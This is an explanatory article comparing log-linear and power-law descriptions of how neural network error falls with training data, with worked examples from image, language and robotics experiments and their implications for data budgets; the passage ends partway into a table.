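# Logarithmic improvement of neural network error with training data, and what it means for data budgets

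## Learning curves and the formulas that describe them

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. For instance, a training procedure can show it labeled photographs and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. More examples usually make a better network, but the improvement tends to be slow. Each time the number of examples grows tenfold, the error falls by a fixed amount in some measurements and by a fixed proportion in others. These two patterns look similar over a small range of dataset sizes, but they give very different estimates of how much data a reliable system needs.

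### Inputs, training data and test error

A network receives every input as a list of numbers. The length of the list is the input dimension, and "high-dimensional" means only that the list is long. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the photograph becomes a list of 1,440,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The lecture also uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which take 3,072 numbers each. Each of these smaller pictures can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 axes, much as two coordinates fix a point on a map.

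Real inputs vary in far fewer ways than that. If a camera circles a parked car, almost every pixel changes, but one number, the camera's angle, accounts for all of it. The intrinsic dimension is how many such numbers are needed to describe how real inputs vary. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that it can be much smaller than the input dimension.

The training set is the collection of examples a network learns from. Its size, n, may be measured in images, words or hours of recording. Some networks learn first from a large general dataset (pretraining) and then from a smaller one for a specific task. For these networks, one has to say which dataset n refers to.

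Test error is how often, or by how much, the trained network is wrong on examples it did not train on. Using separate examples matters because a program can do perfectly on its training examples without having learned anything useful. Li and colleagues describe one that stores every training image and gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored one. It is always right on the training images, since each is most similar to itself. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, therefore sets aside 10,000 images for testing and leaves 50,000 for training. Ideally both sets come from the same source and contain common and rare cases in their natural proportions. The long tail consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the total.

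### One training run for each point

A learning curve plots test error against training set size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it more exactly as a learner's expected error on new data after training on n examples, averaged over the possible training sets of that size. To draw one, an experimenter picks several sizes, perhaps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, trains a new network on a random sample of each size, and tests every network the same way. Each point takes a separate training run, so *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) needed 11,536 runs for 1,648 curves of seven points each.

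Training one network on all the data and recording its error along the way produces what Viering and Loog call a training curve rather than a learning curve, although many researchers use "learning curve" for both. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) warns that statements about a curve's shape are meaningless unless the writer says what is on the horizontal axis.

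The two plots differ for two practical reasons. First, training adjusts the network in small steps, and the usual schedule shrinks those steps towards the end of the planned run. A network measured halfway through is still taking larger steps, so it does worse than one whose schedule ended there. Second, networks often go through the same examples several times. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) therefore counts the number of different examples separately from the total number seen, including repeats.

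Learning curves can be fitted with fewer full training runs. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) proposes one long run per network size, with short branches at chosen points in which the adjustments to the network taper off. This cuts the number of full runs roughly tenfold. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found that even ordinary mid-run measurements improve the fitted curves of language models, provided one discards roughly the first tenth of the run. They also report that language models which differ only in their random starting numbers can differ in loss by up to 4 percent. A curve with one run per point includes that noise, which is a problem when the gain from more data is only a few percent.

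### Two formulas

The first formula describes a log-linear curve:

error = a − b ln n

Here a and b are constants fitted to the measurements, and ln is the natural logarithm, which grows by about 2.3 whenever n grows tenfold. Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowers the error by the same amount, about 2.3 times b. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 requires 9,000 new ones, while the same improvement starting from a million requires nine million. The curve is a straight line when plotted with a logarithmic data axis and a linear error axis.

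The second formula is a power law:

error = A n^(−α) + floor

The floor is the error that remains however much data one adds. Part of it comes from the task, since some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify. Another part, which Novikov calls the approximation error, arises when the network is too small or too simple for the task. The error above the floor is reducible, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as data is added. A tenfold increase in data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−α), leaving 32 percent of it if α is 0.5, 45 percent if α is 0.35 and 79 percent if α is 0.1. The curve is a straight line on two logarithmic axes if the floor is zero or has been subtracted.

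Suppose a network is wrong on 30 percent of test images after training on 1,000 examples and on 25 percent after 10,000. A log-linear curve through those two points predicts 20 percent error at 100,000 examples, 15 percent at a million and none at a billion. A power law through the same points, with no floor, has an exponent of about 0.08 and predicts 20.8, 17.4 and 10 percent at those three sizes. At 100,000 examples the predictions are less than a point apart, and ordinary noise could hide the difference. They are close because n^(−α) equals e^(−α ln n), which is approximately 1 − α ln n when α ln n is small. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) reports the same near-coincidence in data on how fast people walk in cities of different sizes.

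Neither formula can hold for all n. With enough data, the log-linear formula gives an error below zero, which is impossible, so Viering and Loog regard it as suspect. The power law fails when n is small. Bryant and Liu point out that it gives an infinite error as n approaches zero, whereas a network that has learned nothing does no worse than guessing. Zhao and Ren therefore treat the power law as a description of the middle of the curve, between the plateau where the network is still guessing and the error floor.

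### How much data a lower error takes

The power law gives a simple rule for the price of improvement. Say n examples leave a reducible error of A n^(−α), and the aim is to divide that error by k. The required number of examples, m, satisfies

A m^(−α) = A n^(−α) / k

The constant A cancels, which leaves (m/n)^α = k, and so

m/n = k^(1/α)

Cutting the reducible error by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as much data. Zhao and Ren derive the case k = 2, where halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

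| Exponent α | Data needed to halve the reducible error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | about 7 times | about 720 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Since A has dropped out, a better network design that lowers A but leaves α unchanged reduces the error at every training set size without changing the factor by which the data must grow to halve it. A small increase in α, from 0.1 to 0.12, reduces that factor from about 1,000 to about 320.

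The rule applies only to reducible error, so a floor can greatly increase the data needed to reach a modest target. Suppose a system has a total error of 10 percent, of which 4 points are a floor that no amount of data can remove. Halving the total error to 5 percent then requires cutting the reducible part from 6 points to 1. With α at 0.35, that takes about 170 times the data, compared with about 7 times if there were no floor.

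On a log-linear curve, each successive halving of the error takes a smaller multiple of the data. In the example above, where each tenfold increase removed 5 points, going from 30 percent to 15 takes three such increases, or 1,000 times the data. Going from 15 percent to 7.5 takes about 32 times more. Under the matching power law, every halving takes about 6,300 times more data. Extrapolating the log-linear curve therefore gives a more optimistic forecast, despite its reputation for slow progress. A data budget, meaning the amount of data and money planned for reaching a target error, depends on which curve applies.

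### Loss, error rate and bounded scores

"Error" can mean several quantities, which need not follow the same curve. The error rate is the share of test cases the network gets wrong. Loss is a finer measure, based on the probability a classifier normally gives to each possible answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. (This logarithm is unrelated to the logarithm of n.) The test loss is the average over the test set. In the worked example of Li and colleagues, a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.13 and a wrong class 0.87, for a loss of 2.04. Giving ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of about 2.3.

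If further training raises that probability from 0.13 to 0.45, with 0.55 still on the wrong class, the loss falls to 0.80 but the error rate does not change, because the model still picks the wrong class. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) makes this point about language tasks, where cross-entropy can improve while accuracy is still at chance.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) models it as an S-shaped function of loss, because weak models score near chance and strong ones level off near 100 percent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the shape in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Suppose an answer consists of T tokens (words or pieces of words), all of which must be right, and the loss per token is L, with no floor above zero. The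 chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), so the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−LT). They study computing power, but the algebra is the same for data.

Suppose the loss follows a power law with α = 0.5 and LT starts at 10, where accuracy is practically zero. Five successive tenfold increases in data raise accuracy to 4, 37, 73, 90 and 97 percent. Between 4 and 73 percent, accuracy gains roughly 35 points per tenfold increase, so a plot of only that stretch would look log-linear. A plot of the same networks' loss would show a power law, and both descriptions would be correct for the quantity plotted. Towards the end, the error rate also behaves like a power law, falling from 27 percent to 9.5 and then to 3.1, because it nearly equals LT when both are small.

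Viering and Loog distrust the finding that scores on image-recognition tests rise with the logarithm of the data, because a score with a maximum cannot keep rising that way indefinitely. Near the top of the scale, points of accuracy also become a poor guide to effort. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy adds less than one point but cuts the error rate tenfold. If the error rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.35 and no floor, that gain takes about 720 times as much data.

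## Experiments that found a straight line against the logarithm of the data

The image-recognition result that Viering and Loog distrust comes from a 2017 experiment at Google. Language researchers had found the same kind of straight line in 2001, and robotics researchers found two more in 2026.

### Early results on text

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested four simple learning programs on a grammar-checking task, choosing between commonly confused words such as "principle" and "principal". The task needs no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. They collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem before. They trained each program on growing portions of this text and tested it on a million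 words from the Wall Street Journal, which supplied none of the training text. None of the four programs was a modern neural network, though one, the perceptron, was a forerunner.

Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words appeared to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, up to a billion. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy on "among" and "between" from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, an average of 2.8 points for each tenfold increase, and on "then" and "than" from 96.2 to 98.8 percent. A thousand times more text removed a little under half of the errors on the first pair and about two thirds on the second.

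*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) examined how translation quality changed with each doubling of the text used to train a language model, which at the time meant the part of a translation program that estimates how likely a sentence is in the target language. Translation researchers came to expect a roughly fixed gain from every doubling. A fixed gain per doubling is a straight line against the logarithm of the data, and a tenfold increase, which is about 3.3 doublings, gives about 3.3 times that gain.

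### Three hundred million photographs

By 2017 image-recognition networks had grown from 7 layers to more than 100, but researchers still trained most of them on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labeled pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. A program had chosen the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about a fifth of them were wrong. For example, it sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories were also very uneven in size, with more than two million pictures of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

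Sun and colleagues first trained networks with the same 101-layer design to predict the labels of JFT images, using random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and the full set of 300 million. They then trained each pretrained network further on a smaller dataset for a different task and tested it on that task. One task was object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a photograph and naming the object. Another was semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as "person" or "car". Each task's dataset stayed the same size, so n here counts only pretraining images.

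On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the main detection score rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of pretraining images. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the objects a network finds with how many of its boxes are right, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how well a box must fit. The printed tables give two of the four points, 31.9 for 30 million images and 36.8 for 300 million, so a tenfold increase in data added 4.9 points. The 31.9 comes from a side experiment on the number of label categories. Pretraining on 30 million images with only 941 categories gave 31.2, which suggests the extra categories contributed little.

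A second detection dataset and the segmentation task showed the same pattern. In detection, the line was straightest when Sun and colleagues froze most of the pretrained layers and trained only the last part of the network. In image classification, pretraining on JFT, which has about 250 times as many images as ImageNet, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 percent.

The researchers described this line in different tones. The first version of the paper says that performance "increases linearly with orders of magnitude of training data" and stresses that there was no plateau even at 300 million images. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a blog post by one of the four researchers (Gupta, 2017), calls the relationship logarithmic. A revised version of the paper concludes that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data". All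 three describe the same measurements. Joel Hestness and colleagues, who found power laws in their own 2017 experiments, questioned the logarithmic reading.

### More images also meant more training

Sun and colleagues compared the networks after each had gone through its own subset four times, so the number of training steps grew with the amount of data. The network trained on 300 million images took ten times as many steps as the one trained on 30 million, and some of the 4.9 points may come from the extra steps.

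Their other measurements suggest that this share could be large. On the full JFT collection, going from 1.3 passes to 4 tripled the number of steps and raised the detection score from 35.0 to 36.8, with no new images. If that rate held, ten times the steps would add nearly 4 points without more data. This estimate is rough, because the 35.0 appears to have been measured mid-run and so is probably too low, and because small subsets may benefit less from repetition.

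Longer training had an even bigger effect with ImageNet. Pretraining on the same 1.2 million images gave a detection score of 22.2 after 3 passes and 34.5 after 150. The higher score beats the 31.9 from 30 million JFT images seen four times each. ImageNet's labels are cleaner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, but it shows how much a score can depend on things other than the number of images.

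The line may also understate the value of data. Gupta points out that the team kept training settings suited to a million images, because searching for better ones would have taken too much computing. Four passes through JFT already took two months on 50 graphics processors, and the full schedule called for about ten passes. Larger networks also gained more from the data. Switching from ImageNet to JFT pretraining raised the detection score of a 50-layer network by 1.9 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3.0. The slope of 4.9 points per tenfold increase is therefore specific to one network and one training schedule, and changing either could have made it steeper or shallower.

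The line also applies to only one kind of data. Every network finished its training on the same detection photographs, so the line measures how much general web images improve a detector. More photographs with hand-drawn boxes might help much more or much less per image. Gupta leaves that question to future work, and someone planning to pay for such boxes cannot use this line to estimate their value.

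### Twenty thousand hours of first-person video

Robots that learn by imitation usually need a person to steer them through each task many times, which is slow and expensive. Video of people using their own hands is much easier to collect. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a robot-control network on 20,854 hours of such video, recorded by people wearing head cameras in homes, shops, factories and schools. Software estimated the positions of the wearer's wrists and fingers and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The network receives an image and a written instruction and predicts the next short stretch of movement.

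Zheng and colleagues pretrained separate networks on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data. They tested each on 2,000 held-back recordings, using the average squared difference between predicted and recorded movements as the validation loss, and took the lowest loss each network reached. This removes much of the problem with Google's equal passes, because the networks with 1,000 and 2,000 hours eventually stopped improving or got worse, so more steps would not have helped them. The networks with 10,000 and 20,000 hours improved throughout training, so a longer run might have lowered their losses further.

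The five losses fell almost exactly on a straight line against the logarithm of the hours, D. The fitted equation is

loss = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

with an R² of 0.9983, meaning that the line accounts for 99.83 percent of the variation among the five points.

The equation cannot be right as printed. It gives a loss of zero at about 3,000 hours and a negative loss at 10,000 and 20,000, but an average of squared differences cannot be negative. Rounding does not explain this, since even the most favorable unrounded constants give a loss slightly below zero at 20,000 hours. Perhaps the logarithm should be to base 10, in which case the loss falls from 0.015 to about 0.011, or perhaps D should be in thousands of hours, in which case it falls from 0.024 to 0.015. Both corrections keep the line straight, but the error falls by roughly a quarter with the first and by more than a third with the second.

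Zheng and colleagues also tested the networks on a real robot, after training each one further on demonstrations of the test tasks, usually 100 per task. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose with each increase in pretraining video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000. This result matters because a network can predict recorded movements well and still fail once its own mistakes change the scene, a problem that closed-loop driving tests also address.

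The robot score has a maximum of 1, however, and gives partial credit, such as 0.1 for picking up the syringe. The score rose by 0.41 as the data grew twentyfold, which is about 0.32 per tenfold increase. At that rate, a straight line would reach 1 at around 170,000 hours. The measured range may be the middle of an S-shaped curve, as with accuracy on multi-token answers.

### Stereo video, and a test with equal training

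Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, repeated the measurement with stereo video, which shows each scene from two cameras side by side and so contains information about depth. They used 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. Each smaller subset was part of the next larger one and had the same mix of sources, which reduces the chance that one subset happened to contain better material. As in EgoScale, they took the lowest error that each network reached on held-out recordings. Their fit is

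error ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 ln D

This line gives sensible values. The error falls 18 percent for ten times the video, from about 0.063 at 2,000 hours to 0.051 at 20,000. These are hours of raw recordings, before Bi and colleagues removed poor material. If they removed the same share of every subset, counting only the remaining hours would shift the line sideways without changing its slope.

In the same project, pretraining on human video raised a real robot's average success over five tasks from 0 to 51 percent. But Bi and colleagues ran that comparison with the whole pretraining program, which also included more than 100,000 hours of ordinary single-camera video. They did not report robot success for each subset, so the straight line in their data describes only prediction error.

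Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, pretrained networks on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of first-person human video, again with each subset inside the next. Every network got the same number of training steps, so those with less video saw it more often. The robot and simulation data also stayed the same. Both measures of performance on the real robot rose with every increase in video. Success over four tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, rose from 50 percent with no human video to 65 percent with all of it, and a score that gives partial credit rose from 69.4 to 87.5 percent.

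This is better evidence than Google's that the additional data itself helps, since extra training steps cannot explain the gain. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. Ma and colleagues did not fit a formula, a network with zero hours cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, and the other four sizes span only a factor of four. Each success rate also comes from 80 attempts, so chance could easily move it by 5 points, and the whole gain from 50 to 65 percent is 12 more successes.

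Another of their comparisons used the same videos with different labels. Without any movement labels, the videos raised success only from 50 to 52.5 percent. Adding the estimated arm movements brought it to 56.3 percent, and adding the finger movements brought it to 65 percent. A curve measured in hours of video with one kind of label may therefore be a poor guide to the value of an hour with another.

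### What four or five points can show

Apart from the early work on text, these curves cover a narrow range of data. The Google experiment has four points over a thirtyfold increase, EgoScale has five over a twentyfold increase, and Motus2 has four over a tenfold increase. Over ranges this narrow, a power law with a small exponent is also nearly straight against the logarithm of the data.

The Motus2 equation shows how closely a power law can match a straight line against the logarithm of the data. A power law with no error floor, drawn through the equation's values at 2,000 and 20,000 hours, has an exponent of about 0.09. At 4,000 and 10,000 hours it differs from the straight line by less than half a percent. If chance differences between robot networks are even a quarter of the 4 percent that Choshen and colleagues found for language models, one run at each size is not enough to distinguish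 the two curves. The difference would be clear only with much more data. At two million hours, the straight line predicts an error of about 0.028 and the power law about 0.034.

The very high R² in EgoScale is also only weak evidence for a logarithm over a power law. If the printed equation should have used a base-10 logarithm, and the true curve were a power law with the same first and last values, a straight line fitted to the five points against the logarithm of the data would have an R² of 0.998. That is practically the same as the value Zheng and colleagues report. An R² this high does rule out an erratic relationship and a sharp plateau within the measured range.

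I would put the most weight on a more modest reading of these experiments, that error fell by a similar amount each time the data grew by the same factor, over the ranges measured.

### Diminishing returns

Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns". This is true on a logarithmic axis, where the line had not begun to flatten by 20,000 hours of video. Each doubling of the video lowered the loss by about as much as the previous doubling.

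Their own formula, though, implies diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. On a curve of the form a − b ln D, one more hour lowers the loss by about b/D, so an extra hour at 20,000 hours lowers it one-twentieth as much as an extra hour at 1,000.

If returns had not diminished, every additional thousand hours would have lowered the loss as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours did. By 20,000 hours, the total reduction would have been 19 times as large as that first reduction. On the fitted line, it was about 4.3 times as large. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond their data, but they expect substantial room for further gains. If the line continued, repeating the improvement between 1,000 and 20,000 hours would take 400,000 hours of video in total.

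## Experiments that found a power law, and how to tell the two curves apart

Later in 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks to translate German into English, predict text, classify photographs and transcribe speech, and found that the learning curves for all four kinds of task followed a power law. The training runs used about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

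### The best network at every size

Hestness and colleagues shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, with the largest about 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They scored every network on the same held-out examples. Unlike the Google team, they searched for the best network at each size by trying different numbers of parameters, and usually several settings of the training procedure, and keeping the lowest error. Their curves therefore show how error falls with more data when the network is also enlarged and retuned.

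| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Translation | share of wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | share of wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Image classification | error rate | 0.309 |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | 0.35 |
| Image classification | top-5 error | 0.488 |

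In their summary, Hestness and colleagues give a range of 0.07 to 0.35 for the exponents, but this leaves out the exponent for top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. According to these power laws, halving the error takes about 10 times as much audio in speech recognition and about 39,000 times as much text in word prediction.

Changing the network's design hardly affected the exponent. For word prediction, two-layer networks, four-layer networks and networks of a quite different type all had exponents within about 1 percent of 0.0656, although the four-layer networks were about 1.5 percent less accurate throughout. Two very different speech recognizers both had an exponent of 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, and that the exponent probably depends on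 the task or the data.

For language, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked out how the data could determine the exponent. A network can learn to use a word d places back only if the statistical link between words that far apart stands out from sampling noise, which is about 1/√n for n words of training text. If the link weakens as d^(−β), the network can learn to use words up to about n^(1/(2β)) places back. Using more distant words makes the next word easier to predict. If the remaining uncertainty above the floor falls as d^(−γ), the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−γ/(2β)), so the exponent depends only on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated β and γ for computer-written short stories and for Wikipedia articles, and their predictions closely matched the learning curves of two families of network.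 The argument assumes that a network quickly learns to use the words within its reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks.

### Three regions, and a weakness in the evidence

Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into the same three regions as Zhao and Ren: guessing, the power law and the floor. Their 1,000-class image classifiers did little better than guessing until they were trained on about 25 pictures per class. Hestness and colleagues reached the floor only on toy problems, so their results on real tasks give no direct evidence of how high the floor is.

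The largest training sets often gave errors somewhat above the power law. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, since large networks are harder to train, and in word prediction further tuning did bring the points back to the line or just above it. This is reasonable engineering, but it weakens the test of the formula, because the results will tend towards a power law if only the points above the line get more tuning. Viering and Loog note that the power law appeared only after substantial tuning, and that Hestness and colleagues neither tried a rival formula nor reported how well theirs fitted overall.

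### Fixed networks and growing networks

In translation, the exponent varied almost threefold depending on the procedure used. Hestness and colleagues first fitted a power law with a floor to results from networks of fixed size. The exponent was 0.360 for a network of 17 million parameters and 0.300 for one of 48 million. When they instead used the best network at each training set size, the exponent fell to about 0.128. Halving the error takes 7 to 10 times the data at the first two exponents and about 225 times at the third.

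These exponents describe different quantities. A network of fixed size stops improving when it runs out of capacity, and the fitted floor accounts for that flattening. In speech recognition, for example, a network with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The exponent for a fixed-size network describes how fast its error approaches that floor. The curve of best networks switches to a larger network before the smaller one levels off, and it has no fitted floor, so its exponent describes how fast total error falls. A planner who can enlarge the network needs the exponent from the curve of best networks, while one whose network must fit on a small chip needs the fixed-size exponent and the floor.

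### Exponents for language models

Later work on language models produced a similar spread. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula that has no floor. For a very large network it reduces to

loss = (c/n)^α

where n is the number of training tokens and c is a constant. Viering and Loog report that this pattern held only when network size and computing time grew along with the data.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula with a floor and two separate power laws:

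loss = floor + C/M^c + A/n^α

Here M is the number of parameters. Their data exponent α was 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, refitted the same formula and got 0.366. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the exponents differed because the team's fitting program had stopped too early. It had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers triggered the stop. Cutting the data term tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much text with the old exponent and about 540 times as much with the corrected one.

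The premature stop also made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues published a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a related quantity, which determines how to divide computing power between a larger network and more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with 115 dots and found a range more than forty times as wide as the published one.

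The corrected exponent of 0.366 is more than five times the 0.066 that Hestness and colleagues found for word prediction, but much of the difference may come from the floor. For a very large network, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 2.88 at one billion tokens, 2.28 at ten billion and 2.01 at 100 billion. A power law without a floor has an exponent of about 0.10 when fitted to the first two losses and about 0.05 when fitted to the last two.

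More recent fits have not settled the number. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, applied Hoffmann's formula to two newer collections of training runs and found data exponents of 0.24 and 0.31. They then raised the two power-law terms together to a further power k:

loss = floor + (C/M^c + A/n^q)^k

If M is very large, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the loss above the floor falls as n^(−qk), so the exponent comparable with α is qk. With the fitted values, this exponent is about 0.16 for the first collection and 0.20 for the second. The new formula was also better at predicting runs larger than any used in the fit. The improvement was large for the second collection, with an average error of 0.7 percent against 5.2 percent, and slight for the first.

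The fitted floor fell as well, from 0.45 to 0.03 in the first collection and from 1.75 to 1.14 in the second, so an exponent quoted without its floor is of little use for planning. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the first collection's real floor is near zero. None of the runs went far enough for the loss to level off, so the measurements cannot separate a floor from a term that is still falling slowly.

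### Why a shallow power law resembles a logarithm

Hestness and colleagues thought it curious that Sun and colleagues had found a logarithmic trend in the Google data, and they believed that Banko and Brill's results on confusable words followed a power law. Both readings are possible, since a power law through the error rates for "among" and "between" at a million and a billion words has an exponent of only about 0.09.

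To see why small exponents cause this ambiguity, start at some training set size where the error is e₀, and let r be the factor by which the data has grown since then. A power law with no floor gives

error = e₀ r^(−α) = e₀ e^(−α ln r)

The standard series for the exponential function turns this into

error = e₀ [1 − α ln r + (α ln r)²/2 − …]

The first two terms are a log-linear curve with slope b = α e₀. The third term begins the bend that distinguishes a power law, and it is small whenever α ln r is small. Since r is a ratio, the size of this term depends on the range of data sizes in an experiment, not on the absolute amount of data. After a tenfold increase in data, the third term is less than 1 percent of the starting error if the exponent is 0.05, and about a third of it if the exponent is 0.35, as for image cross-entropy. A steep power law therefore bends visibly within one tenfold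 increase, while a shallow one can look straight over several.

Suppose a network is wrong on 20 percent of test cases after a million training examples and on 18 percent after ten million. The table extends three curves through those two measurements.

| Training examples | Log-linear curve | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 18% | 18% | 18% |
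| 100 million | 16.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| 100 billion (10^11) | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| 10^16 | 0% | 7.0% | 11.1% |

Each tenfold increase in training data lowers the error by 2 percentage points on the log-linear curve and by 10 percent of its current value on the power law without a floor, which has an exponent of about 0.046. At 100 million examples the two curves differ by only 0.2 points. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the size CIFAR-10 uses, chance alone typically moves an error rate near 16 percent by almost 0.4 points. Reducing that variation to 0.1 points would take about 135,000 test pictures, and differences between training runs would add further variation.

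One way to tell the curves apart is to compare the gain from each tenfold increase in data with the previous gain. The gains are equal on a log-linear curve, but on any power law, with or without a floor, each gain is 10^(−α) times the previous one. In the example, the first three gains are 2, 2 and 2 points on the log-linear curve; 2, 1.8 and 1.62 on the power law without a floor; and 2, 1.6 and 1.28 on the one with a 10 percent floor. Extending the range of dataset sizes helps much more than adding sizes within it, because the bend grows with the square of ln r.

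The floor makes the test harder, because a power law with A = b/α and a floor of a − b/α gets arbitrarily close to the log-linear curve a − b ln n as α shrinks toward zero. Its floor is then far below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. A fitting program that allows negative floors can therefore report a power law when the data follow a logarithm. Among power laws with a floor of zero or higher, the one in the table, which has no floor, comes closest to the log-linear curve through the same two measurements.

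### Two meanings of "log-linear"

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, object that the log-linear relationship Sun and colleagues claimed "holds only when asymptotic error is zero", meaning when there is no floor. They do not specify the axes. Their own formula, a power law plus a floor, becomes a straight line on two logarithmic axes if the floor is removed. But Sun and colleagues used a logarithmic axis only for the data and plotted the detection score on a linear one. On those axes, a power law without a floor still bends, as the table shows.

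The objection is therefore correct for a line on two logarithmic axes, but not for the line in the Google paper. The problem with that line is that the detection score has an upper limit.

### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A curve that starts at the level of guessing and ends at a floor must be flat at both ends and steep somewhere between. One formula with this shape is

error = floor + (start − floor) / [1 + (n/n₀)^α]

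where "start" is the error of a network that has learned nothing and n₀ is the training set size at which the network has covered half the distance to the floor. Plotted against ln n, it is an S-shaped curve. At n₀ the curve stops bending one way and begins to bend the other, so its curvature there is zero and the stretch around it is nearly straight.

An S-curve that starts at 100 percent error, with no floor and an exponent of 0.5, falls from 73 to 27 percent while the data grows about 55-fold. Over that range, a straight line between the two endpoints, plotted against the logarithm of the data, stays within 0.7 percentage points of the curve. Google's detection curve and the robot scores in EgoScale both covered narrower ranges of data. After another tenfold increase in data, the straight line would give an error of 0.3 percent and the S-curve 10.4 percent. A further tenfold increase would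 make the line negative, while the S-curve would give 3.5 percent.

Far beyond n₀, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the formula becomes a power law with exponent α. One curve can contain all three of Hestness's regions and also look log-linear in the middle, so whether a logarithm or a power law fits better may depend on which part of the curve an experiment covered. A straight line through the EgoScale robot scores would reach the maximum of 1 at 170,000 hours of video. An S-curve between 0 and 1 through the first and last of those scores gives about 0.89 at the same number of hours.

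### Comparisons of many formulas

The formula that best fits the measured points is not always the one that best predicts new points, a distinction Mohr and van Rijn (2022) stress in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*. A data budget depends on how well the formula predicts new points.

Many of the comparisons that Viering and Loog reviewed favored a power law with a floor, but some did not. One study found that a logarithm fitted best across four datasets. Its author had reservations, because the fit gave most weight to the early part of the curve and the comparison did not include a power law with a floor. In another study, which tested a program that builds decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve had the lowest error on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13, but the study scored the formulas only on the points used to fit them. For deep networks,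 Viering and Loog regard the power law as no more than a good candidate.

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), in *LCDB 1.0*, made a much larger comparison. They collected learning curves for 20 learning programs on a nominal 246 datasets, averaging 25 training runs at each training set size. They fitted 15 formulas to the early part of each curve and ranked them by how well they predicted the error at the largest size. The ranking also included a sixteenth entry, which predicted that the error would not change after the early part of the curve. The table gives some of the average ranks, where lower is better.

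| Prediction method | Average rank among 16 |
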